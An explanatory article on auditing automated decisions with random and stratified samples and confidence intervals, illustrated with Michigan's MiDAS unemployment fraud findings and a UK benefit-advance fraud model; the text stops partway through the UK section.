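# Auditing automated decisions with stratified samples and confidence intervals

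## How a sample gives evidence about decisions nobody reviewed

An audit of automated decisions measures how often a computer system decides wrongly. Public agencies use such systems to select benefit claims to investigate, online platforms to remove posts, law firms to sort documents, and employers to rank applicants. The systems soon make more decisions than a staff of reviewers could check, so an auditor reviews a sample and draws a conclusion about all of them. Accountants and census offices worked out how to do this long before software made the decisions. The European Commission's *Guidance on sampling methods for audit authorities* (2013), written for the bodies that check regional spending in the European Union, covers several versions of the method. The mathematics is the same whether a program or an official made the decision.

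The *population* is all the decisions the audit draws a conclusion about, such as every claim a system scored in one year. The *sampling frame* is the list from which the auditor draws the sample. The two should match but often don't. If the log leaves out claims that applicants abandoned halfway, no sample from the log will contain one, however large the sample is, and the conclusion applies only to the logged claims. Arthur Bowley, whose 1912 study of the English town of Reading was an early sample survey, stressed the need for a complete frame, according to *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history published by Statistics Canada. In an audit, the list usually comes from the *audited party*, the organisation whose decisions the auditor is checking, and sometimes the audited party runs the whole audit itself.

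For each sampled decision, a reviewer gives a verdict, called the *reference label*, and the auditor counts the automated decision as right only if it matches that label. Reviewers also make mistakes, so if they label carelessly, the measured error rate is only the rate at which the automated decisions disagree with them.

### Right and wrong decisions

Suppose a system screens 10,000 benefit claims for fraud and flags 500 of them. Suppose also, unrealistically, that reviewers have had time to label every claim.

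| | Fraudulent (reference label) | Honest (reference label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Unflagged | 100 | 9,400 | 9,500 |
| Total | 400 | 9,600 | 10,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that deserved a flag, here 300 of 500, or 60%. *Recall*, which medical writers call sensitivity, is the share of items deserving a flag that got one, here 300 of 400, or 75%. *Prevalence* is the share of a population that has a given property, and fraud has a prevalence of 4% in this table. Platforms often count views instead of items, so a rule-breaking post seen a million times counts for more than one seen twice. The overall error rate is 300 wrong decisions in 10,000, or 3%, only one percentage point lower than if the system had flagged nothing.

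An auditor who reviews only flagged claims can estimate precision but nothing else in the table. Recall depends on the 100 frauds that the system missed, which make up about one in 95 of the 9,500 unflagged claims. A random sample of 500 unflagged claims would contain about five of them. Measuring recall therefore requires many reviews, and the estimates tend to be based on only a few missed frauds.

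### Why the draw has to be random

In 1925 the International Statistical Institute accepted two ways of choosing a sample, according to a history of the field by the statistician Ken Brewer. Investigators could select at random or "purposively", by picking groups that together resembled the whole. Over the next two decades random selection steadily became compulsory. Much of the reason was Jerzy Neyman's *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934), which criticized in detail a large purposive sample that had gone wrong.

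The sample came from the Italian census of 1921. The authorities were about to destroy the original forms, and two statisticians, Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani, had to choose a part to keep. They chose 29 of the country's 214 districts so that the averages of seven known characteristics matched the national averages. The averages of other characteristics often did not match. When Gini and Galvani compared how values were spread across the population, the agreement was worse still, even for the seven characteristics they had matched on. Neyman argued that an estimate from a purposive sample depends on assumptions about how the known characteristics relate to the unknown ones, and that only a much more extensive enquiry could test those assumptions. The estimate may happen to be accurate, but the investigator cannot know this from the sample.

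Random selection removes the need for such assumptions because the auditor sets each decision's chance of entering the sample. Suppose 2% of a system's decisions are wrong. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 wrong decisions, and the probability that it contains 40 or more is far below one in a thousand. This holds whether the errors cluster in one office, fall on one day of the week or follow no pattern. So if reviewers find 40, a true rate of 2% explains that result very poorly. Successful appeals don't support this kind of inference, because claimants chose which decisions to appeal and nobody knows with what probabilities. An auditor can therefore learn little from a thousand upheld appeals about the people who never appealed.

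How far off is a random sample likely to be? The usual measure is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the sample's error rate and the population's. For a sample of $n$ decisions from a population of $N$ with true error rate $p$, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

The right-hand fraction, the *finite population correction*, falls to zero as the sample grows to include the whole population. When the sample is a small part of the population, the fraction is close to 1, so the result depends on $n$ but hardly at all on $N$.

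The number of decisions an auditor needs to review barely grows with the size of a large population, though many people expect it to be a fixed percentage. *Sample Design for Audit Populations* (Norris, 2018) deals with claims that health providers submit to California's Medicaid programme. Auditors extrapolate the overpayments in a sample to all the claims, and the provider has to pay the money back. One audit population in the paper has 21,000 claims and another has 1.7 million. Suppose the auditor expects an error rate of 2% and wants to estimate it to within one percentage point at the usual 95% confidence level. Under Norris's sample-size formula, the auditor needs 727 claims from the smaller population and 753 from the larger, which is about eighty times the size. If the auditor reviewed 1% of each population instead, the margin would be about 1.9 points either way for the smaller one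 and 0.2 points for the larger, which would require 17,000 reviews.

The strength of a sample's evidence depends on the number of separate draws, so it is safer to draw individual decisions than whole days of them. Neyman compared an investigator who samples a few big districts to a gambler who stakes £100 on one throw. A hundred bets of £1 would almost certainly have kept the gain or loss within about £20. An auditor who pulls the complete logs of ten random days may have many thousands of decisions, but if a faulty software update spoils whole days at a time, they provide little more evidence than ten draws.

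### Strata and weights

An auditor who already knows something about the population can use that knowledge and still sample at random. The auditor divides the population into non-overlapping groups, called *strata*, and draws a separate random sample from each. This is stratified sampling, the only method Neyman would recommend for general use.

Take a constructed case. A system makes 400,000 decisions a year. Of these, 95% concern people who write in the majority language, and the system gets 1% of them wrong. The other 5% concern people who write in a minority language, and there it gets 21% wrong. The error rate of the whole is

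$$0.95\times 1\%+0.05\times 21\%=2\%$$

and more than half of all the errors fall on a twentieth of the people. The stratified estimate is this same sum with sample rates in place of the true ones. If $W_h=N_h/N$ is the share of the population in stratum $h$, and $\hat p_h$ is the error rate that reviewers found there, then

$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h$$

Equivalently, each sampled decision carries a *weight* $N_h/n_h$, the number of decisions in the population that it stands for. If the auditor reviews 500 decisions in each language, a majority item stands for 760 decisions and a minority item for 40. An auditor who forgot the weights and simply counted would find about 110 errors in 1,000 reviews and announce an error rate of 11%, more than five times the truth. (Michigan's automated fraud findings supply real figures for a sum of this kind.)

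This mistake can also lower the estimate. *Stratified Evaluation*, a chapter in the online guide to an audit-sampling package, works through a retailer with 20 branches, where auditors found 115 errors in 2,575 sampled items. Pooling the items gives an error rate of 4.47%, while weighting each branch by its size gives 5.98%. The pooled estimate also has a narrower uncertainty range (3.7% to 5.3%, against 4.3% to 8.2%), because pooling assumes that the branches do not differ, though the chapter's plots show that they differ a lot. A compromise, which uses a statistical model to let data from all the branches inform the estimate for each one, gives about 4.2%. If the auditor's threshold is 5%, the choice of method determines whether the estimate falls above or below it. The weighted sum assumes the least about how similar the branches are, which is a good reason to choose it before anybody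 has seen the data.

The variance, which is the square of the standard error, adds up across strata as well. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, a method for auditing the test scores of language models, use the standard estimate of it, which one can write as

$$\text{Var}(\hat p)\approx\sum_h \frac{s_h^2}{n_h}\left(1-\frac{n_h}{N_h}\right)W_h^2$$

$s_h^2$ measures how much the sampled items in a stratum vary. For right-or-wrong verdicts, it is approximately $\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)$. The factor in brackets is the finite population correction again, applied to each stratum separately. Stratifying improves precision because differences *between* strata do not enter the formula. An auditor who can sort decisions into nearly uniform groups therefore removes most of the sampling error.

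There remains the question of how many reviews each stratum should get. Under *proportional allocation* every stratum has the same share of the sample as of the population. Neyman showed that this is not generally the best division. He split the variance into three terms, only one of which depends on how the auditor distributes a fixed number of reviews, and that term vanishes when

$$n_h\propto N_h S_h$$

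where $S_h$ is the spread (the standard deviation) within the stratum. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*. A stratum earns more reviews by being large and by being mixed. One in which almost every decision is right needs few, since one review there is much like the next.

$S_h$ is hard to know in advance because it depends on the error rates the audit is supposed to discover. For a survey of Polish workers, Neyman's colleagues first drew a pilot sample of 235 districts to estimate the spreads, then a main sample of 1,621 out of 123,383. Neyman warned that a wrong guess about $S_h$ can leave the auditor worse off than proportional allocation. He thought proportional allocation was the best general advice when one can't tell beforehand which questions the data will be used to answer.

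With 1,000 reviews, the results for the two languages are as follows. The margins are plus or minus percentage points at the 95% confidence level, calculated with the textbook formula.

| How the auditor divides 1,000 reviews | Minority-language items | Margin on the total | Margin on the minority rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strata | about 50 | 0.87 | 11.3 |
| Proportional | 50 | 0.82 | 11.3 |
| Neyman | 177 | 0.71 | 6.0 |
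| Half and half | 500 | 0.85 | 3.6 |

Proportional strata barely improve on a plain random sample here. Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the total, which is the only thing it optimises. Surprisingly, splitting the reviews evenly (bottom row) estimates the total almost as precisely as proportional allocation does, and it estimates the minority rate to within 4 points instead of 11. An auditor who cares about the 21% has to choose the allocation with that in mind before drawing the sample.

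### What 95% refers to

Neyman's 1934 paper also introduced the term *confidence interval*. In his construction, an auditor takes each possible true error rate, such as 2%, and chooses a range of sample results that would be unsurprising if that rate were true, meaning that together they would have a probability of at least 95%. Once the actual sample is drawn, the interval consists of every rate whose range includes the result. The interval misses the true rate only when the result falls outside that rate's range, which happens in at most 5% of draws, whatever the true rate is.

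So the 95% describes the procedure. An auditor who uses it on a hundred audits should expect about five intervals to miss the true rate, and can't tell from the intervals alone which ones they are. Neyman's theory doesn't support saying that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying inside a particular interval, such as 1.3% to 3.1%. The decisions have already been made and a fixed share of them are wrong, so the interval either contains that share or it doesn't. Only the auditor's selection of the sample involves chance. Norris makes a similar point when she compares an audit population to a coin that somebody has already tossed a finite number of times.

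The interval accounts only for error from random sampling. It does not widen when decisions are missing from the sampling frame or when reviewers pass doubtful cases. The 95% confidence level also applies only to a single interval, computed once. Auditors need a different kind of interval if they watch a running result and stop when they like it, which matters for audits of AI agent transcripts. They also need a different kind if they publish figures for dozens of groups at once, as in bias audits of hiring tools.

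### When errors are rare

Most textbooks offer a shortcut to all this. Take the error rate in the sample, $\hat p$, and go 1.96 estimated standard errors to each side:

$$\hat p\pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$$

The shortcut assumes that the sample rate follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), which works reasonably well for a rate near one half in a large sample. Audits tend to involve rates far from one half or smaller samples. If reviewers find no errors in 300 decisions, $\hat p$ is zero, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. That interval implies that the system makes no errors, which 300 decisions are not enough to establish.

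Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the normal interval contains the true rate. When the true rate is 0.5%, coverage gradually rises with sample size to 94.5% at 591 items, then drops to 79.2% at 592. When a sample contains exactly one error, the upper end of the interval is about $2.96/n$, which is just above 0.5% at $n=591$ and just below it at $n=592$. About 15% of samples contain exactly one error, so at 592 items all of their intervals stop containing the true rate. The intervals from samples with no errors, another 5%, already missed it. Coverage then recovers as the sample grows, until at 954 items the intervals from samples with two errors also fall below the true rate and coverage drops to 85.2%. Nearly all the intervals that miss the true rate lie below it, which favours the audited party.

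Textbooks typically address this problem by requiring a sample large enough to expect five errors, or ten. Brown and colleagues collected such conditions from eleven popular texts and found them of little help. Even in very large samples, coverage can be 87.5% or less when the five-error rule is met, and 92.6% when the ten-error rule is met. Opoku and Banahene found a milder shortfall in their own setting. They enumerated every possible audit of 50 items from a population of 1,000 in which few items showed any effect, and found coverage of 91.3%, rising to 94.7% with 200 items. When an audit has fewer than 200 items, or fewer than 30 with a non-zero result, they now use a far more cautious interval that doesn't rely on a bell curve. In several of their audits, this widened the margin from around 3 points to 19.

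Two better intervals for a plain error rate have existed since the 1920s and 1930s. The *Wilson interval* goes back to Neyman's question and asks, of each candidate rate, whether the sample result lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error which that candidate itself implies. The textbook formula uses the standard error implied by the sample, and that is why it collapses when the sample happens to be clean. With $X$ errors in $n$ items and $\kappa=1.96$, the Wilson interval is

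$$\frac{X+\kappa^2/2}{n+\kappa^2}\pm\frac{\kappa\sqrt n}{n+\kappa^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{\kappa^2}{4n}}$$

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses the exact probability of drawing each possible number of errors instead of the bell curve. It discards a candidate rate only if, at that rate, the probability of a count at least as high as the one observed, or of one at least as low, would be under 2.5%. For 300 reviews, the three methods give these results.

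| Errors found in 300 | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.26% | 0% to 1.22% |
| 3 | −0.13% to 2.13% | 0.34% to 2.90% | 0.21% to 2.89% |

Clopper-Pearson coverage never falls below 95%, but for many true rates it is well above that, so the intervals are wider than necessary. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and prefer Wilson, or a similar interval based on a Bayesian prior, for small samples. For samples above 40, they suggest the simpler Agresti-Coull interval, which in effect adds two errors and two correct decisions to the count before applying the textbook formula. Wilson's coverage drops to around 84% when the expected number of errors in the sample is about 0.18, because finding a single error puts the lower end of the interval above the true rate. An auditor worried about understating the error rate can accept this overstatement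 more easily than the normal interval's tendency to fall below the true rate. When money or a legal finding depends on the result, Clopper-Pearson's guaranteed coverage, which neither side can dispute, seems worth the extra width.

"We checked and found nothing" is the claim most open to abuse, so it helps to calculate how high the error rate could be when a sample contains no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ random decisions are all correct is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives very nearly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean reviews, the auditor can put an upper limit of 1% on the error rate with 95% confidence. (The table shows slightly more than 1% because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance that the upper limit falls below the true rate.) In a population of 400,000 decisions, a 1% limit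 allows up to 4,000 wrong ones. Fifty clean reviews give a limit of nearly 6%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 reviews without an error.

### Combining strata that show few errors

Stratification makes this worse because it spreads a small number of errors over several samples. If reviewers find no errors in a stratum, $s_h^2=0$ and its term disappears from the variance formula, as if they had reviewed the whole stratum. One solution is to compute a Clopper-Pearson upper limit for each stratum and take the weighted sum. This is safe if each limit has a higher confidence level than the total, but the sum is high because it puts every stratum at its upper limit at once. For example, suppose reviewers find no errors in 150 reviews from each of two equal strata. The 97.5% limit for each stratum is 2.4%, so the 95% limit for the total is also 2.4%, whereas 300 error-free reviews of an undivided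 population would have given 1%.

Election auditors in Colorado faced a version of this problem. The state requires *risk-limiting audits*, in which officials inspect randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, or have counted every ballot by hand. Counties with about 98% of the voters had machines that let auditors compare an individual paper ballot with the machine's record of it. The other counties had no such records, so auditors there could only read the votes on the paper ballots. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (Ottoboni, Stark and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to combine the two kinds of evidence.

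Call the reported margin $V$ votes. The reported winner did not really win if errors in that candidate's favour add up to $V$ or more across the strata. Nobody knows how such a total would divide between them, so SUITE goes through every possible division. For each set of shares $\lambda_s$ that sum to 1, it tests the hypothesis that every stratum $s$ contains errors of at least $\lambda_s V$. If the outcome is wrong, at least one of these divisions must be true. Each stratum yields a *P-value*, the probability of evidence at least this favourable to the winner if the stratum really did contain its share of the error, and a formula due to the statistician R. A. Fisher combines them:

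$$\chi(\lambda)=-2\sum_s \ln p_s(\lambda_s)$$

Small P-values make $\chi$ large. With two strata and a 5% risk limit, the auditors can rule out a division when $\chi$ exceeds 9.49. They may stop only when they can rule out every division. With two strata, $\lambda_2=1-\lambda_1$, so the divisions lie along a single line and a computer can search them quickly.

The same reasoning applies to an audit of decisions if "errors of at least $V$" is replaced by "a total error rate of at least some ceiling". With 150 clean reviews in each of two strata, the hardest division of the errors to exclude is an even one. If both strata had an error rate of 1.57%, each had about a 9% chance of coming up clean. Either result alone would be weak evidence against that rate, but Fisher's formula combines the two into a P-value of 5%. The upper limit on the total error rate is therefore about 1.6%, down from 2.4%,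 without any assumption that the strata resemble each other. Fisher's formula is general-purpose, and here it gives a higher limit than necessary. Because the two strata are equal in size and in number of reviews, one can calculate the chance of 300 clean results directly for each division, and the worst case brings the limit back to 1%. Ottoboni and colleagues allow other combining formulas for this sort of reason, but they require every division to be checked, because an omitted one might be the true one.

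They attach two conditions that apply well beyond elections. First, if the auditors may enlarge the sample after seeing the result, the tests within the strata have to allow for repeated looks, or the real risk can be much larger than the stated one. Second, the method assumes a sound sampling frame, which here means that the paper ballots are complete and trustworthy, and somebody has to check that separately.

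### Strata and reporting axes

Strata affect how precisely the auditor knows the total. What a reader sees depends on the *reporting axes*, the characteristics by which the auditor breaks down the published results, such as language, age or the stage of a process. People confuse the two because the same characteristic often serves as both, but an auditor can stratify by one characteristic and report by another, or stratify carefully and publish a single number.

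Suppose the 400,000 decisions come from four regions, each with 100,000 decisions and the same mix of languages. Every region then has 95,000 majority-language decisions with 950 errors and 5,000 minority-language decisions with 1,050 errors, for a total of 2,000 errors. The error rate is 1% for majority-language decisions and 21% for minority-language decisions, but a table by region would show 2% in every region, and a reader would reasonably conclude that the system treats everyone alike.

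Better sampling would not help the reader of the regional table. Even if the auditor reviewed all 400,000 decisions and reduced every interval to zero width, the four figures would still be 2%, because they are correct. Gini and Galvani's districts had the same defect, in that agreement on the characteristics somebody chose to check was little evidence about the others. Stratifying by region may still be sensible if regional offices keep separate files and can draw their samples independently. It adds no precision here, because the regions don't differ, but it does harm only when the decisions are divided in no other way.

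A small sample can show that the minority-language error rate differs from 1% even when it can't measure that rate precisely, so sample size is a weak reason for an audited party not to publish a breakdown by language. A proportional sample of 1,000 contains only about 50 minority-language decisions. If reviewers find 10 errors among those 50, the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 33%. That margin of about 11 points either way is much wider than the one-point margin for the total, but the interval still excludes 1%. With two errors in ten decisions, the interval would run from 6% to 51%, which would still be reason enough to draw a larger sample.

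The reply is stronger when nobody recorded the language of each decision. The auditor then can't stratify by language before drawing the sample, so can't request 500 minority-language reviews. But reviewers can note the language of each decision as they read it, which adds a thousand entries rather than 400,000.

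## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, the state of Michigan let a computer program decide whether people claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. The state later reviewed nearly every fraud finding that the claimant had not appealed. Such thorough reviews are rare, so auditors hardly ever learn the true error rate of the population they sampled. In Michigan, one can compare an early partial review with the full one and work out how well a small random sample would have done.

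### How the system found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The program used logic trees, which are branching sets of fixed rules, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeals case brought against one of the contractors. It found fraud if a claimant failed to return a questionnaire or picked certain multiple-choice answers.

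The agency also misused wage records. Employers reported pay by the quarter, and the agency averaged the total over the whole quarter. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would therefore seem to have earned wages all quarter and lied about it.

Robert Charette reports in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* that the number of people suspected of fraud rose fivefold. The state added a penalty of 400%, so a claimant accused of taking $1,000 owed another $4,000, which the state could collect from wages and tax refunds. Some of the accused lost homes or went bankrupt. In the summer of 2017 the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*. A class action did not end until January 2024, when a court approved $20 million for about 3,000 claimants, according to Gretchen Carr's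 *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

### The reviews

Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, released the first results in December 2016. According to Bridge Michigan, the agency had re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 fraud findings. Of these, it had confirmed 1,462 and overturned the other 20,965, or 93%. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the agency had by then repaid $5.4 million to 2,571 people.

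Levin called for a review of the remaining cases, and the agency agreed in January 2017. By May it had reviewed 14,454 more cases and reversed 47.5% of them. It finished the review in August. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures, which include the first batch.

| Who made the finding | Unappealed cases | Share reversed |
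|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then staff | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The bottom line is the weighted sum from the previous section with real numbers in it. Computer-only cases make up 64% of the population and staff-involved cases 36%, so

$$0.64\times 85\%+0.36\times 44\%\approx 70\%$$

The exact count of reversals was 43,928, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

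Human involvement may have reduced the errors, but the table does not prove that it halved them. The program referred some cases to investigators and settled others by itself, and the two kinds of case probably differed from the start.

### Why the totals differ

Accounts of MiDAS give different totals for the number of fraud findings. The reported total was 53,633 in December 2016. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency in May, gives "roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people." In August the total was 67,739 cases involving 49,910 people, made up of 62,784 unappealed cases and 4,955 that claimants had taken through appeals. None of these announcements explains the growth.

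The mix of cases also changed. In May the agency put the staff-involved cases at about 28,000, but the final count was 22,589. Computer-only cases rose from "more than 20,000" to 40,195. The agency reclassified thousands of cases, found thousands more that the computer had decided alone, or did both. For an auditor, this is a problem with the sampling frame, because a random sample drawn in December 2016 from a list of 53,633 could not have included any case that the agency added later.

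Other discrepancies come from confusing cases with people. Charette writes that more than 34,000 individuals were wrongly accused. That figure appears to be 85% of the 40,195 computer-only cases, but one person could have several cases. Carr's figure of about 40,000 wrongly accused people resembles the agency's early count of everyone whose case was under review, including people whose findings the agency later upheld.

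The final 70% excludes the 4,955 appealed cases. This makes little difference, since the reversal rate for all 67,739 cases would be 72% if every appeal had succeeded and 65% if none had. The dates are those of the findings, not the claims. The Detroit Free Press reported in *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* (2017) that MiDAS also reviewed claims from as far back as 2007.

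### What the first batch could not show

The 93% figure became the best-known number from the affair. The headline of Michigan Public's *State review* gave it as the share of the state's fraud findings that were wrong, although the article said the state had reviewed only some of them. Carr, writing after the 2024 settlement, still gives 93% as the system's error rate.

The first batch was large, with 42% of the findings known at the time, but it was not drawn at random, so the textbook formula for a confidence interval did not apply. The formula would have put the reversal rate for all 53,633 findings between 93.2% and 93.7%. The actual rate in the full review was 23 points lower.

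The agency had instead picked the batch by type, choosing cases that the computer had "auto adjudicated". The remaining cases had also started with the computer, but "later included involvement by agency staff and contact with the claimant", according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). It was proper to start with the findings most likely to be wrong, since those claimants most urgently needed a correction. But the agency had selected on a characteristic that went with a large difference in reversal rates, which were 85% for the auto-adjudicated cases and 44% for the rest.

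Without any assumption about the 31,206 cases outside the batch, the 22,427 reviews show only that the reversal rate for all 53,633 cases was between 39% and 97%. The rate would have been 39% if every case outside the batch was sound, and 97% if every one was wrong.

The first batch does not seem to have represented even the computer-only cases. No source reports this as a finding, but it follows from the published figures if the batch lay wholly within the 40,195 computer-only cases, as the agency's descriptions suggest. An 85% reversal rate means about 34,170 reversals among those cases. The first batch accounted for 20,965 of them, which leaves about 13,200 reversals among the other 17,768 cases, or 74%. An auditor who applied the batch's 93% rate only to computer-only cases would therefore still have overestimated the rate for those not yet reviewed by 19 percentage points.

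The reason for that gap is unclear. Perhaps the agency began with the plainest mistakes, its reviewers grew stricter in 2017 about reversing findings, or the cases added to the category late were different. The reversal rate also seems to have fallen, though by less, among the staff-involved cases. The agency had reversed 47.5% of the first 14,454 by May, so for the final rate to be 44%, it must have reversed only about 38% of the remaining 8,135. This assumes that none of the cases reviewed by May changed category afterwards, which the shrinking total makes doubtful. Neither early figure came with a warning that the cases reviewed later might have a lower reversal rate.

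A random sample of 50 cases would have been a better guide than the first batch of 22,427. If reviewers had drawn 50 of the 62,784 cases at random and reversed 35, the Wilson interval for the reversal rate would have run from 56% to 81%. That interval is wide, but it contains the actual rate of 70% and excludes the first batch's 93%. Appealed cases were also a poor guide because people chose whether to appeal. Bridge Michigan cites a state audit that found fraud in just 8% of appealed claims, which is close to the 7% of findings that the agency upheld in the first batch but far from the 30% it upheld among all the unappealed cases.

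### What counted as an error

The reference labels came from the agency's own second review of its findings. This could have biased the review toward upholding them, but the agency reversed seven in ten. It also had some influence over how the reversals were interpreted. The Talent Investment Agency stated that in most of them, the claimant had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

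The May breakdown is more exact but covers only staff-involved cases. In 72% of reversals, the original finding relied on averaged quarterly wages. The U.S. Department of Labor had since disallowed this practice, so reviewers reversed the finding unless the employer could supply weekly wages, and many employers didn't. New information from the claimant accounted for 15% of reversals, and information that reached the agency after the decision accounted for 7.5%. Reviewers concluded that there had been no overpayment in only 5%. The remaining 0.5% were cases that the state's hearing office had sent back.

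So a reversal often meant that the agency could not prove fraud with acceptable evidence. This is the right test for a 400% penalty, since a person should not have to pay one without proof. But if the agency's account is right, MiDAS would have had a much lower error rate if reviewers had checked only whether each person received too much. Because the error rate depends on the question reviewers are asked, an auditor has to settle that question before they start.

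The reviews covered only flagged cases, so they measured only precision and cannot show how much fraud MiDAS missed. By the agency's later judgement, precision was 15% for cases the computer handled alone and 56% for cases where staff had been involved.

### An audit of 400 cases

Suppose an auditor in 2015 had a complete list of the 62,784 cases and time to review 400. Taking the final reversal rates as the true rates, one can calculate how precise the auditor's estimates would have been. The margins of error are in percentage points either way, at the 95% confidence level.

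| How the auditor divides 400 reviews | Computer-only / staff-involved | Margin on the total | Margin on computer-only | Margin on staff-involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strata | about 256 / 144 | 4.49 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Proportional | 256 / 144 | 4.04 | 4.4 | 8.1 |
| Neyman | 225 / 175 | 3.99 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| Half and half | 200 / 200 | 4.02 | 4.9 | 6.9 |

Stratifying cuts the margin of error on the total from about 4.5 points to 4.0. A plain random sample would need about 90 more reviews to match that. Stratifying adds no work if the list already shows which cases staff had handled.

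Neyman allocation barely improves on proportional allocation here. The staff-involved cases are closer to an even split than the computer-only ones, but the difference in spread is too small to matter much. A bad guess at the rates would also have made little difference. An auditor who guessed 93% for computer-only cases and 50% for staff-involved cases would have reviewed 187 of the former and 213 of the latter, and the margin of error on the total would have been 4.06 percentage points.

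Stratifying the sample gives the auditor a separate error rate for each group. With proportional allocation, the estimates would be 85% plus or minus 4 points for accusations made by the computer alone and 44% plus or minus 8 points for the rest, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The pooled figure of 70% understates the error rate for the first group and overstates it for the second. A manager deciding what to repair could not tell from the pooled figure that more than three quarters of the reversals came from the computer-only cases.

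A simple random sample would also give both answers if reviewers recorded who had made each finding. Stratifying fixes the number of cases from each group in advance, which matters more when one group is small. In Michigan, the decisive choice was how to break down the results. The calculations above are possible only because the state published its final results by who had made each finding.

### The federal samples

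States were already drawing random samples of unemployment decisions while MiDAS was running, because two federal programmes require it. Either programme could have caught the problem only if its sampling frame included fraud findings.

The Benefits Timeliness and Quality programme reviews how well states handle disputed questions of eligibility. Under the programme's handbook, which the U.S. Department of Labor revised in March 2012, fraud findings belonged in the sampling frame. The list of issues to sample includes "fraud administrative penalties" and the decisions of the state unit that pursues overpayments. However, states had to leave out overpayment notices about earnings that the claimant had not contested, such as those found by matching claims against wage records. *ETA 9052* (2017), which describes the federal report on which the frame is based, contains the same exclusion.

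This exception might have covered many of MiDAS's findings, since many started from wage records and a claimant who never answered the questionnaire had not contested anything. Such cases were outside the sampling frame if Michigan treated them as uncontested notices, but inside it if Michigan reported them as fraud determinations. The federal rules set out what states should report, not what Michigan actually reported, so it remains unclear whether the frame included MiDAS findings in practice.

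The other programme, Benefit Accuracy Measurement, checks whether decisions were correct. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Operations Handbook* (2012) sets out separate sampling frames for paid claims and for three kinds of denial. A week of benefits that MiDAS later classified as fraudulent could have entered the sample of paid claims when the state first paid it, but the investigator would have checked the payment, not the later accusation. A finding that denied benefits because of unreported income could in principle have entered one of the samples of denials, but the exception for uncontested earnings applies there too, so the same doubt remains.

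Even a frame that contained every MiDAS finding might not have been enough. The quality review has only two strata, one for disputes about why a job ended and one for everything else, including fraud. A large state had to review at least 50 cases from each stratum per quarter, or at least 400 from the second over the eight quarters in which MiDAS issued findings. If fraud findings had been a tenth of that stratum, reviewers would have seen about five a quarter. The review scores fact-finding and reasoning but does not measure whether a decision was accurate. If all five fraud cases had failed and nine in ten of the other cases had passed, the stratum would have scored 81%, above the 75% that the federal standard requires.

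## The UK model that scores requests for benefit advances

In Michigan, reviewers examined only the people the computer had flagged for fraud, so nobody learned how much fraud it missed. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to detect fraud in requests for benefit advances, and its staff also check a random sample of the requests the model rates as low risk. The department has published only one figure based on this sample, but together with a few of its other figures, it shows that the model misses most of the fraud.

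Universal Credit is the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance to live on until their first payment arrives, and they repay it later. In the financial year 2024-25, the Department for Work and Pensions paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. These figures come from *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment of its own model that the department published in July 2025.

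Officials used to meet claimants face to face before paying an advance, until the department opened online applications. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, then found about 100,000 suspected frauds in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. The department introduced several controls in response, including the model, which has been in use since May 2022, according to Civil Service World's *Fraud and error*.

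The model uses data from an incoming claim to calculate the probability that the request for an advance is fraudulent. It was trained on the outcomes of past requests. Requests rated high risk go to an employee, who looks at the available information and approves or declines them. Other requests skip this check, though separate fraud controls may still stop them. The Department for Work and Pensions' December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes the model only as a supervised classifier, which sorts requests into high risk or not. The department withholds the model's architecture, its training data and the scale of its use, on the grounds that these details could help fraudsters.

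### The random sample of low-risk requests

The employees who check referrals also receive some low-risk requests, which the department picks at random. They see no score, and nobody tells them that a model sent the request. Otherwise they might check high-risk requests more closely and so refuse more of them, which would make the model seem more accurate than it is. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* criticised an earlier assessment, from February 2024, for not mentioning that staff may trust a computer's suggestions too readily. Hiding the score addresses that concern well.

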